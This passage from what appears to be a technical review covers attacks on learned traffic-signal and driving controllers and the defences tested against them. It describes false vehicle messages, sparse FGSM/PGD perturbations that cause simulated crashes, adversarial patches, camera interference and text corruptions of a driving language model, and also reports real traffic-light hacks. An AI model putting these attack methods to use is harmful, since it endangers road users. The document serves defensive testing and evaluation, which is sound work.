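The studies do not show whether learned signal controllers are more or less vulnerable than conventional ones. Ten false vehicles per lane nearly tripled the average wait in Cologne, and one false vehicle nearly tripled total delay in the worst I-SIG test, but the junctions, attackers and measures all differed. A fair comparison would send the same false reports to a learned controller, an actuated signal and an optimizer like I-SIG at the same junction, as Shereen and colleagues did for voltage controllers in a microgrid. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that replacing a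 neural network with conventional optimization does not protect a signal that accepts vehicle messages without verifying them.

### Attacks on many junctions

Recent attacks on networks of signals still rely mainly on false messages. In 2025, Liu and others used a copy of the controllers to design false vehicle movements across a network. A 2024 attack by Ren and others strikes only when the controllers' decisions appear critical.

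Saleh and colleagues adapted both methods to the Cologne junction. With ten invented vehicles per lane, the first raised the average wait to 15.2 seconds, about the same as under their own attack. The second altered only 4% of the reports and left the wait at 5.2 seconds, because the controller was rarely close to choosing a different phase. The second method's threshold would need adjusting for each site, so this result does not show that well-timed attacks fail in general. It also does not show whether disruption at one junction would spread to others.

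The design of the controllers may affect how far a false vehicle count spreads. In *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulation of five junctions on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Each policy receives vehicle counts from its own junction and its immediate neighbours. Sharing counts helps the signals coordinate, but it also means a false count at the middle junction would reach three policies.

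This design could also slow an attacker down, because the phases follow a fixed order and, in the paper's example, a policy can change each green by at most 8 seconds per cycle, within set limits. False reports would have to influence at least three cycles in a row to stretch a green from 15 seconds to 39. The Cologne controller, by contrast, can choose any phase every ten seconds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced these features to cope with changing traffic and to meet drivers' expectations, but did not test the effect of false reports. They list changing traffic, unstable signal timing and the difficulty of scaling up to many junctions as obstacles to deployment, but not attackers.

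### Interference with real signals

In 2020, two Dutch security researchers showed that false messages can change real traffic lights. They faked the messages that a smartphone app sends to signals when a cyclist approaches. They could turn cycle lights green from anywhere, making other traffic wait at red. InfoconDB's *Hacking Traffic Lights*, the listing for their conference talk, says more than ten municipalities had connected some of their cycle lights to the affected systems. DutchNews' *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reported plans to manage all traffic at some 1,200 junctions over the internet.

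Four years later, another Dutch researcher turned a light green by imitating the radio signal of an emergency vehicle. DutchNews' *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reported that tens of thousands of lights were vulnerable. According to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, the attack can work over long distances and at several junctions at once. NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers* (2024) explained that the only remedy was to replace equipment, which road authorities expected to take until at least 2030.

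These demonstrations are the closest real-world counterparts to the Cologne attack. In both, a false message indicated that someone was waiting or approaching, and the signals responded as designed.

In the best-documented case of sabotage, two Los Angeles traffic engineers broke into the city's control system during a labour dispute in August 2006. They later admitted disconnecting four signal control boxes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (2008). No accidents were reported, but the signals took four days to recover fully. Automotive Fleet's *Engineers Hacked L.A. Traffic System as Part of Labor Protest* instead reports that the pair programmed very long red lights on the busiest roads. In both accounts, insiders controlled the signals directly rather than through false readings.

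Weak passwords have made direct access possible for outsiders too. Michigan Public's *U of M researchers find traffic lights can be hacked* (2014) reported that a university team found signal radios with default passwords and no encryption. WIRED's *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem* (2026) described an April 2025 attack in which someone used default passwords to replace the recorded messages on pedestrian buttons at about 20 junctions in Silicon Valley, changing only the audio.

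Intruders also reached city networks and water systems in the United States in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a 'state of emergency' after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026) described an attack that disrupted emergency call routing in Suisun City and reported federal warnings about internet-connected controllers at water plants, but it did not mention traffic signals. None of these cases involved a learned controller, but this is weak reassurance because so few signals use one.

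### How exposed each use is

A signal's exposure depends heavily on whether it accepts messages from vehicles. The table applies the four exposure questions to a single junction, a network of signals and variable speed limits like those near Nashville.

| Use | Who could alter the inputs | How fast harm follows | Independent protection | Sites sharing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single junction | A driver with an altered transmitter, if the signal uses vehicle messages; otherwise someone with access to the sensors, cabinet or authority's network | Minutes; under 20 minutes to block a road in the I-SIG tests | Hardware that prevents conflicting greens but not long delays | One, or many if a supplier reuses the policy |
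| Network | The same people at any junction, or anyone who can deceive a shared app or data service | Minutes at each junction; nobody has established how far the delay spreads | The same hardware at each junction | A few to hundreds |
| Variable speed limits | Someone with access to roadside sensors or their communications | About 90 seconds to control a sensor's whole average | Limits on the difference between neighbouring signs, and drivers' own view of the road | 67 gantries near Nashville |

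At a single junction, the main harm is delay, and staff who notice it could switch the signals to a fixed plan. In Cologne, however, this would have raised the average wait further, from 28.4 seconds under the strongest false queues on one road to 38.9 seconds under the fixed plan. An authority should therefore compare the fixed plan with the attacked controller before deciding when to switch, looking at the wait on each road as well as the average.

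Tests of controllers for a road network should include false messages sent to several junctions at once. An attacker using an app doesn't need a car at each junction, and a queue that causes tolerable delays at one junction could block the next if it reached that far.

Variable speed limits that rely on radar instead of vehicle messages are harder for a passing driver to influence. But a false limit affects fast-moving traffic, so tests should measure harm by missed warnings and sudden differences in speed, not waiting times. The closest published attacks on highway control target ramp meters, the signals that regulate cars joining a freeway. Huang, Wong and colleagues cite a 2016 study of these in which the attackers had direct access to the control system. An authority considering speed limits set by a learned controller would need to commission its own tests with false sensor readings.

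## Testing driving policies

False readings in a moving car can cause a collision, whereas false reports to a traffic signal mostly cause delay. In tests on a simulated left turn, attackers usually caused a crash by falsifying the readings at only two or three moments. However, the attackers could change any number the policy read, and the policies were small networks with 26 inputs, much simpler than the software in a road vehicle.

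### Three ways to mislead a vehicle

An attacker can alter what a car's sensors detect. A printed patch on a road, sign or building changes the camera's view, and sound or electromagnetic waves can disturb the image the camera records. Neither method requires access to the car, but the waves must come from equipment within range.

An attacker can also alter the processed state. In many designs, this is a list of the surrounding vehicles' positions and speeds that perception software produces for the driving policy. Changing this list generally requires access to the car's computers or internal network, unless some of the data arrives by radio.

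The third way is for another road user to provoke an error, for example by cutting in or braking suddenly, which requires only a car.

The best-documented attacks on DRL driving policies alter the processed state. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that physical attacks are costly, depend on conditions such as the surroundings, and often work only in the situation they were designed for, while digital attacks expose a policy's weaknesses more systematically. This is a good reason to use digital attacks in research, but the resulting collision rates only show how fragile a policy is and don't indicate how likely anyone is to exploit it.

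### Crashes from two or three false readings

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the traffic simulator SUMO to attack policies that turn left across traffic at a junction without signals. Each policy takes 26 numbers as input: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. It controls only acceleration and braking. Its reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of 15 metres per second, minus 1 if the car crashes.

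An adversary that earned the reverse of this reward could score well just by making the car drive slowly. Fan and colleagues therefore rewarded their adversary only for collisions. At each step, the adversary chooses whether to attack and a target acceleration for the car. FGSM or PGD then calculates false readings that push the policy towards that acceleration.

The table gives collision rates over 100 turns of at most 30 steps each, with attacks generated using FGSM. The "random" attacker picks a random target acceleration at almost every step. FNI-RL is a DRL method designed for safe driving, and the other three are general training algorithms.

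| Training method | No attack | Random | Planned, every step | Planned, chosen steps | Average number of chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% | 98% | 96% | 2.5 |
| SAC | 0% | 47% | 94% | 88% | 2.7 |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% | 100% | 94% | 2.0 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% | 100% | 94% | 2.8 |

Attacking only at chosen steps made the attack much harder to notice, with little loss of effectiveness. Collision rates were similar with PGD, at 89 to 98% for these attacks. FNI-RL's safety training gave almost no protection, because the policy still has to recognize danger from the readings in order to avoid it.

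Fan and colleagues also let an adversary override the car's acceleration directly, which caused crashes in 94 to 100% of turns. False readings were therefore nearly as effective as directly controlling the acceleration.

The paper does not give the size of the changes to the readings, so it is impossible to judge whether they were realistic. It also describes the attacker as black-box, although FGSM and PGD require the policy's weights or a good copy of the policy.

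Some of the policies also drove badly without any attack. The one trained with PPO crashed in 10% of turns, and in 32% when traffic was lighter. No authority would approve such a policy, and we can learn little about a competent one from its failures under attack. The FNI-RL result is more informative, since that policy rarely crashed when it wasn't attacked.

*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) tested better driving policies, which crashed in at most 2% of trials without an attack. Its stated attack budget allowed changes of up to 0.05 to each reading, in no more than four of 30 steps. The tasks were the left turn and merging onto a main road from a ramp.

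The researchers mainly wanted to train adversaries more reliably. They collected successful attacks from earlier adversaries, trained a network to imitate these attacks, and used it to guide a new adversary. As the new adversary improved, they reduced the guidance. The table shows the average collision rates for five adversaries trained with guidance and five trained without it.

| Training method of the policy | Left turn, unguided | Left turn, guided | Ramp, unguided | Ramp, guided |
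|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

Guidance made by far the largest difference for the TD3 policy on the left turn. The results of the five unguided adversaries there had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so some had learned to attack much better than others. A tester who trained only one of the worse adversaries would have thought the policy much safer than it was. On the ramp, guidance made the attack on the same policy weaker. A tester should therefore train several adversaries in more than one way and report the highest collision rate.

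The paper doesn't explain how it scales the readings, so it's unclear how large an error a change of 0.05 would be on the road. If the software divided distances by 200 metres and speeds by 15 metres per second, the attacker could misplace a vehicle by 10 metres and misstate its speed by 0.75 metres per second, which would be a serious perception failure. If the readings were in metres, the largest error would be 5 centimetres, which ordinary sensor noise could produce. The paper also doesn't give the length of a step, so four steps can't be converted into seconds.

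### Defences designed for driving

Fan, Wei and colleagues trained a driving policy and an adversary together, in a method they call IGCARL. The adversary earns a reward only for collisions and can alter the policy's readings at every step. The policy must keep its risk of collision low when the readings are true, and its action on false readings must stay close to its action on the true ones. The second constraint would allow braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 5, but not accelerating instead of braking.

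Tests of the method used the same left turn, with 200 turns for each measurement. The table gives the collision rate for each limit on how much an attack could change a reading. DARRL is an earlier defence, trained against an adversary that looks only one step ahead.

| Policy | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| SAC | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
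| DARRL | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| IGCARL | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% |

IGCARL completed every turn when it was not under attack, and 96.0%, 74.5% and 87.2% of turns at the three attack budgets. The abstract's claim that it raises the success rate by "at least 27.9%" is relative. At a budget of 0.05, success rose from 68.2% with DARRL to 87.2% with IGCARL, a gain of 19 percentage points. At 0.01, IGCARL crashed slightly more often than DARRL or an ordinary SAC policy.

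In the last two columns, IGCARL's collision rate falls as the attack budget grows from 0.03 to 0.05. For a single policy, the worst possible rate can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker who may change readings by 0.05 can also change them by only 0.03. If both columns describe the same policy, the adversary with the larger budget missed more damaging attacks, and the true worst-case rate at 0.05 is at least 25.5%. If Fan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each budget, an authority would need the full set of results for the policy it was asked to approve.

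Their tests also show that a small change in action is weak evidence of safety, because testing single observations misses errors that add up over successive steps. The TD3 policy changed its action less than most of the others when the researchers varied individual observations, but it completed only 5% of turns when the adversary could change readings by 0.05, down from 74% without an attack.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), a defence against attacks at a few critical moments. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method, "Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL". That method provides mathematical guarantees and was demonstrated on balancing a pole and avoiding pedestrians.

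In criticality-aware training, the adversary can attack at most five steps per turn. This produces few attacked examples, and ordinary ones could outweigh them during training. Wei and colleagues therefore store the two kinds separately and take half of each training batch from the attacked examples. They also penalize large differences between the policy's responses to true and false readings.

| Largest change to a reading | Completed turns | Collisions | Collisions, best competing method |
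|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 50.5% |
| 0.07 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

The collision rate rose almost ninefold when the budget increased from 0.05 to 0.07. An approval test that stopped at 0.05 would have missed this. Testers should keep raising the budget until the policy fails, then compare the budget at which it failed with the errors that the car's sensors and perception software can produce.

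The policy also drove more slowly, averaging 11.0 metres per second without an attack, compared with 13.0 for the one trained with PPO. Some of its safety may come from lower speed rather than better judgement of false readings. Testing an ordinary policy with a lower speed limit would help separate the two effects. IGCARL averaged 12.6 metres per second, closer to the ordinary policies, so slower driving alone probably does not explain its results.

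Wei and colleagues then tested their policy against attacks at every step, which it had not faced in training. The policy crashed less often than a version trained against such attacks but also completed slightly fewer turns, so it must have run out of time more often. A car that stops halfway across a junction is not necessarily safe, so tests should count unfinished turns separately.

Results for the same method varied widely between papers. Without an attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5% of turns in the IGCARL tests but 18.3% in the criticality-aware tests, although both used a left turn in SUMO with the same default traffic density. All four papers share authors at Beijing Jiaotong University. Independent tests on other junctions and in other simulators would make the case for these defences much stronger.

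### From 26 numbers to a whole vehicle

These policies control only the car's speed, in a simulator that supplies exact readings until the adversary changes them. A road vehicle has to use its sensors to work out where everything is, and other software may modify the policy's decision before the car acts. These extra components give an attacker more to interfere with, but they can also stop the car from acting on a bad decision.

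Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested complete driving programs in CARLA, an urban driving simulator that produces camera images. They used three unmodified programs from a public competition, NEAT, TCP and Rails. Their attacker places a printed patch on a road, sign or building and can't change it afterwards. The attacker knows the weights of the network that processes the images but has no access to the rest of the program, the GPS or any other sensor. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes because the car has no human driver to notice it.

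To design a patch, Wong and colleagues drive the target program past the chosen spot several times and record its camera images. They then search for printable colours that make the network brake or steer wrongly in as many images as possible, allowing for viewing angle, lighting and blur. The final test is closed-loop: the car's actions affect what it sees next.

Misleading the network was often not enough to steer the car off course. NEAT and TCP predict points along a path, and a conventional feedback controller turns these into steering and speed commands. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, both programs steer towards the target instead. Patches that made a car stop often worked on several programs, while steering attacks had to be tailored more to each one.

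A GPS rule helps here because the attacker can't alter the GPS signal. An attacker who could alter it might use the rule to steer the car wrongly. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such rules caused driving errors without an attack. Stopping can be dangerous too, since a car that brakes for no reason on a fast road could be hit from behind.

The choice of programs also limits the result. Wong and colleagues list nine open-source programs from the competition, three of which use lidar, but they attacked only programs without it. A patch that fools a camera would not necessarily fool a program that checks the image against lidar. As far as they know, none of the three attacked programs is used in a deployed system.

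An attacker can interfere with the camera instead of the scene. *AD²* (2026) examines acoustic and electromagnetic interference with cameras, also in closed-loop CARLA tests. As with the left turn, the attack did not have to be continuous, and interfering with some of the frames was enough to degrade driving significantly. The attacks worked even though the researchers had trained them independently of the driving programs. *AD²* also proposes a program that detects the interference, but tests it only against attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who adapted to the detector would need very precise signals, which background noise could disrupt.

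Driving programs can also fail when every sensor works properly. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path from camera images, by adding vehicles that create awkward situations. Both did notably worse than in steady traffic. Testers should check whether a competent human or a conventional controller could have avoided a crash before counting it as a failure, because even a perfect driver can't avoid every collision if another driver is determined to cause one.

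Newer systems add a language model, which can explain a driving decision in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares how physical patches affect several camera-only systems of this type in CARLA. It cites surveys that identify more than 20 designs. These use different sensors and combine images and language in different ways, so results for one design may not apply to another.

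These recent closed-loop tests are closer to a road vehicle than the left-turn studies, but they still use simulators. Other researchers have attacked real vehicles, sometimes on purpose-built courses. Wong and colleagues point out that such tests are expensive, hard to reproduce and specific to one car and setting. An authority would probably need both simulation to search for failures and a smaller number of track tests to check whether those failures occur in the real vehicle.

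### Whether reinforcement learning changes the exposure

Many of the systems that attackers have misled were not trained with reinforcement learning. UniAD and VAD, for example, learn from recorded driving. A system can therefore have this weakness without reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning could still reduce or worsen it.

The closest comparison is *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which tested two versions of Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo. The model takes images and text as input, writes out its reasoning and predicts a path. Nvidia trained version 1 on examples with known answers and added reinforcement learning in version 1.5. The attacker changes only the text, by altering capitalization, scrambling words or adding errors to individual characters. Such errors could also arise accidentally when a car transcribes a passenger's speech.

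On 195 recorded scenes, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried repeated corruptions until one worked, and changed elements of version 1's reasoning in 76 to 89% of cases. In closed-loop tests on 50 simulated clips, they used a single random corruption each time the model ran. This changed the reasoning in up to 62% of clips and the car's path in up to 72%. The path counted as changed if the car moved off course by more than a set amount for a sustained period, after subtracting the error that occurred without an attack. The corruptions also led to more collisions, departures from the road and driving in the wrong lane.

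Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the version with reinforcement learning was more robust in normal operation, but that successful attacks on it could be more dangerous. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning caused either result. A fairer test would train the same network on the same data with and without reinforcement learning, then attack both.

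Crash rates can also differ greatly between reinforcement learning methods. With a budget of 0.01, the policy trained with PPO crashed in 58.7% of left turns and the one trained with SAC in 0.6%. At 0.05, both crashed in more than 90% of them. An authority would therefore learn more from testing the policy it has been asked to approve than from knowing that it was trained with reinforcement learning.

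The Alpamayo tests also suggest that a car's written reasoning is a poor safety check. Corrupted text sometimes changed the reasoning with little effect on the car's path, and sometimes changed the path while the reasoning stayed nearly the same. Filtering the text with simple rules greatly reduced the problem. Developers could also keep passenger instructions from reaching the part of the system that controls the car's immediate movements.

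### How exposed each use is

The answers to the four exposure questions depend on where a vehicle gets its information and how much time it has to correct a mistake. The table describes typical arrangements.

| Use | Who could alter the inputs | How fast harm follows | Independent protection | Vehicles sharing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | Someone who interferes with the sensors, or an intruder in the car's computers; another driver can provoke an error | Seconds | A side sensor that can block the manoeuvre, and an attentive driver if there is one | Potentially every car of the same model |
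| Car following | Someone who interferes with the forward radar or camera, or an intruder; the driver ahead can brake deliberately | Seconds | Emergency braking with its own sensor | Potentially every car of the same model |
| Platoon that relies on messages | Someone who controls a member's transmitter or holds a valid certificate | Under two seconds at close spacing | Each vehicle's own radar, if the gap is long enough | Several vehicles in one platoon, or an entire fleet |
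| Full self-driving | Anyone who can place a patch on the route, disturb a sensor or drive nearby; an intruder or someone who corrupts text input | Seconds | Separate checks on the planned path and other sensors, but no human driver | Potentially an entire fleet |

The effect of attacks on lane changes has the least direct evidence. In the ramp tests, the attacked policy chose only the car's speed and SUMO handled lane changes, so an authority can't use those collision rates to judge a policy that also decides when to change lanes. Tests should include a vehicle in the next lane that is hidden from the policy, since a single missing object may do more harm than small errors in every reading.

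The most important readings for car following are the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. A safeguard that uses the same two readings, such as the failsafe designed for the Interstate 24 cars, could miss the same danger as the driving policy.

A platoon is a group of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. A correctly signed but false message can mislead it, as with traffic signals. Suppose two trucks travel at 25 metres per second with a 10-metre gap, and the front one brakes at 6 metres per second squared while falsely reporting a steady speed. If the rear truck keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by

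½ × 6 × t² = 3t²

metres after t seconds, and the trucks collide after √(10/3), or about 1.8 seconds. With a 30-metre gap, the time is about 3.2 seconds.

The rear truck's radar could detect the braking without any message, but platoons can drive so close together partly because messages give earlier warning than radar. If radar is the only protection against a false message, the gap must be long enough for the truck to stop in time with radar alone, which gives up some of the benefit of the platoon. None of the driving attacks described above involved a platoon, so an authority would need tests in which one member falsely reports its speed or braking.

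Fully self-driving cars give attackers the most points of entry and have no person on board to take over. A single adversarial patch could also affect every passing car that uses the same policy. Tests should therefore repeat a successful attack over many approaches to the same spot, at different times of day and with small differences in position. An attack that works once in a hundred passes may be a minor risk to one car, but a fleet could pass the spot hundreds of times a day.

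## Training a controller to resist false inputs

Developers can train a policy to make false readings less harmful. Some of the grid and driving policies described above improved greatly after such training. But when researchers attacked policies trained this way with new adversaries, much of the improvement often disappeared, and in one case the policy did worse than one with no defence.

### Training on attacked observations

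The simplest method runs an attack during training. At each step, the attack alters the observation, the policy acts on the false version, and the simulator returns the reward for what really happened. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights as usual. FGSM adds one gradient calculation per attacked step, and a 20-step PGD attack adds 20. Wu and colleagues cite work that found the method requires too much computation for some users.

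*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the attack used during training is too strong, the policy gets almost no reward whatever it does and so has nothing to learn from, but that it also learns little from a weak attack.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried training under attack on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A controller trained normally earned a reward of about 3,168 without an attack. One trained with half its steps attacked earned 174, and one trained with every step attacked earned 6. The choice of attack may have contributed to these low rewards. PPO, the learning algorithm, estimates how good a situation is but not how good each action is. The attack therefore used false readings that resembled a bad situation, which don't necessarily provoke a bad action.

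### Penalizing changes of action

Zhang and colleagues instead proposed adding a penalty to the training objective. For each state the policy visits, a program searches the false observations allowed by the budget for the one that would change the policy's action the most. The penalty increases with the size of that change, so the policy learns to act similarly on similar readings. The budget starts at zero and grows during training.

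They justified the penalty with a mathematical bound. Let D be the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed false observation can cause, in any state. If a policy gives the north–south road a green light with probability 70% and the east–west road with 30%, and a false reading makes this 65% and 35%, the change is 0.05. The bound is

loss of value ≤ 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × Rmax × D,

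where the loss of value is the drop in discounted return under the worst possible attack, and Rmax is the size of the largest reward or penalty in one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99,

2 × [1 + 0.99/0.0001] = 2 × 9,901 = 19,802.

A change of 0.05 therefore gives a bound of about 990 times Rmax, which is more than any attack could reduce the return. If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, the best and worst possible returns differ by only 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 times Rmax. The bound is informative only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. If rewards are never negative, D must be below about 0.5%.

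The constant grows quickly as the discount factor γ rises and future rewards count for more. When γ is 0.9, the constant is 182, and the bound is informative for any D below about 11%.

Many controllers, including the one at the Cologne junction, always take their highest-scoring action. For these, D is 0 if no false observation can change the action in any state, and 1 otherwise. The bound guarantees no loss when D is 0 but gives no useful limit on the loss when D is 1.

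Training also doesn't control D, because the penalty adds up the changes in the states the policy visited, while the bound depends on the state where the change is largest. The bound is a good reason to try the penalty, but an authority can't use the bound as evidence that a particular policy is safe.

The penalty often worked well in experiments. A policy trained with it for Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 readings, earned a reward of 6,074 under the worst attack in the 2020 paper, compared with 884 for an ordinary policy. Without an attack, it earned 6,624, more than the ordinary policy's 5,271. On other robots, the penalty lowered the reward earned without an attack. HalfCheetah's fell by about half, from 7,117 to 3,632.

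The penalty also lengthened training. Ordinary training for Atari games took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. With the penalty, it took about 40 hours when the program used gradient steps to search for the worst observation, and 50 when it calculated an upper limit on the change.

### Bounding the training loss

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) introduced RADIAL, which calculates limits on what the network could output for any observation within the budget. It uses these limits in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and does not run an attack during training.

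In the earlier signal-controller example, the Q-values were −307 for a north–south green and −321 for an east–west green. Suppose the program calculates that false readings could move the north–south value anywhere from −316 to −299 and the east–west value anywhere from −326 to −311. The ranges overlap between −316 and −311, so false readings might make the controller choose the wrong green.

One version of RADIAL minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attack, and another minimizes a weighted measure of this overlap. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports that the second version works better in practice for Q-networks, although the first has the stricter mathematical basis.

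The method that needs the least computation to calculate limits on how far false inputs can change the network's output carries a lower and an upper value through each layer, which takes roughly twice the arithmetic of an ordinary pass. The resulting ranges are usually too wide, so training may make the policy less responsive to guard against changes that no attacker could cause, and ordinary performance suffers.

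### Taking turns with a learned adversary

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the policy and training an adversary. The adversary first learns to falsify the readings of a fixed policy, then the policy learns to cope with a fixed adversary, and the cycle repeats until training ends. The policy therefore trains against an attacker that plans ahead and keeps adapting to it.

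Some policies also had a memory of past observations, since a false reading may look normal on its own but be inconsistent with earlier ones. In the small grid-crossing problem, a policy with eight memory states almost cancelled the effect of a fixed adversary that could otherwise repeatedly lead it into a trap.

The table compares the methods on three robots. "Worst attack" is the lowest average reward across six kinds of attack, including more than 100 trained adversaries for each policy.

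| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 | 3,167 | 636 |
| On attacked observations | 5,241 | 447 | 3,469 | −672 | 2,755 | 291 |
| With the penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| In turn with an adversary | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 | 2,559 | 976 |
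| In turn, with memory and a similar penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 | 3,291 | 1,772 |

The combination in the last row did best under attack on all three robots and reduced the ordinary reward by at most 13%. On Hopper, however, the worst attack cut its reward by almost half. Training against the learned adversary alone gave almost no protection to Ant, which has 111 readings. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also notes that this way of training adversaries has difficulty with inputs as large as game images.

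Training controllers to resist false inputs took 5 million simulated steps on HalfCheetah and Hopper, compared with 2 million for ordinary training. Robustness didn't rise steadily during training. Under one strong attack, the Hopper policy with memory and the penalty scored 3,181 after 80% of its training and 2,244 at the end. Continuing the same kind of training on an approved controller could therefore make it less robust.

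### Estimating the worst-case reward

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) describes WocaR, which avoids training an adversary. WocaR learns the usual value estimates and a second set for the worst case, in which an attacker makes the policy take the most harmful action that false readings could cause at each later step. It then trains the policy to score well on both sets.

At the junction, the Q-value of −307 for a north–south green assumed a return of −300 from the next step on. Suppose that an attacker could then mislead the controller into a choice that lowers this to −340. The worst-case value of the north–south green is

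−10 + 0.99 × (−340) ≈ −347.

If an east–west green leads to a situation where false readings can't do harm, its worst-case value stays at −321. A cautious controller would choose east–west, accepting a slightly worse result in normal traffic to avoid a situation an attacker could exploit.

WocaR learns the second set of estimates from experience the policy has already collected, so it needs no extra simulator runs, but it must train another network and work out which actions false readings could cause. The paper reports high robustness and more efficient training than earlier methods on simulated robots and video games. As the junction example shows, a sensible choice can reduce ordinary performance somewhat, and an authority may be willing to accept that loss.

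### Why surviving the training attack proves little

Zhang and colleagues tested the Hopper policy that had been trained on attacked observations. It scored 2,755 without an attack and 2,681 under the attack used in its training. Under a newly trained adversary with the same budget, it scored 291, less than half the 636 that the undefended policy scored under attack. Testing only with the training attack would have hidden that the trained policy was easier to defeat than the original.

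Training rewards the policy for performing well on the false readings included in training. The policy may learn to ignore the pattern one attack produces but remain just as sensitive to others. A new adversary can then look for weaknesses that the training attack never used, including any that training created.

The same problem arises when opponents act strangely instead of falsifying readings. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker won 86% of the time by lying on the ground in odd positions, which made the runner fall over. A runner that couldn't see the blocker's position almost always won, so the original runner lost because of what it observed. Retraining the runner against this blocker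 helped, but a newly trained blocker could defeat it again.

### The case of Go

The strongest evidence that good performance doesn't imply robustness comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

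The opponent plays Go badly by normal standards. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat Go programs without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each defended program.

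| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions constructed to show the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring attack, so the programs had learned to recognize particular examples of it but not the general danger.

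These win rates do not estimate how often a grid or traffic controller would fail. KataGo always received the true board position, and its attackers were limited only by the rules of the game. The closest parallel in infrastructure is an attacker who changes the controller's surroundings without falsifying the sensor readings. A Go program that loses the ring of stones usually loses the game, whereas a signal controller's error may only lengthen a queue, and a separate device may intervene before a grid controller does serious damage.

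The advantage of practising against a copy of a fixed policy does carry over from Go. Go should also be easier to defend, because its exact rules allow perfect simulation and its programs are extremely strong. Developers of a traffic or grid controller have a less accurate simulator and usually far less training experience, but they can restrict the controller's actions, which the developer of a Go program can't do.

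### Filters tested in 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences leave the policy unchanged and try to clean its sensor readings during operation. They appeal to buyers because the policy needs no retraining, but their tests often omit an attacker who adapts to the defence.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for a simulated highway driving policy. One adds random noise to the policy's 25 input readings. The other two reconstruct the readings from patterns found in normal driving, one with a small neural network and the other with a simpler statistical method. The policy receives the average of the three results.

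| Highway test | Average reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 3% |
| FGSM attack, no filter | 5.87 | 50% |
| FGSM attack, best single filter | 7.15 | 24% |
| FGSM attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 9% |

The best single-filter figures come from two filters, one with the highest reward and the other with the fewest collisions. In a second task, merging onto a highway, the three filters together reduced the collision rate under attack from 69% to 2%.

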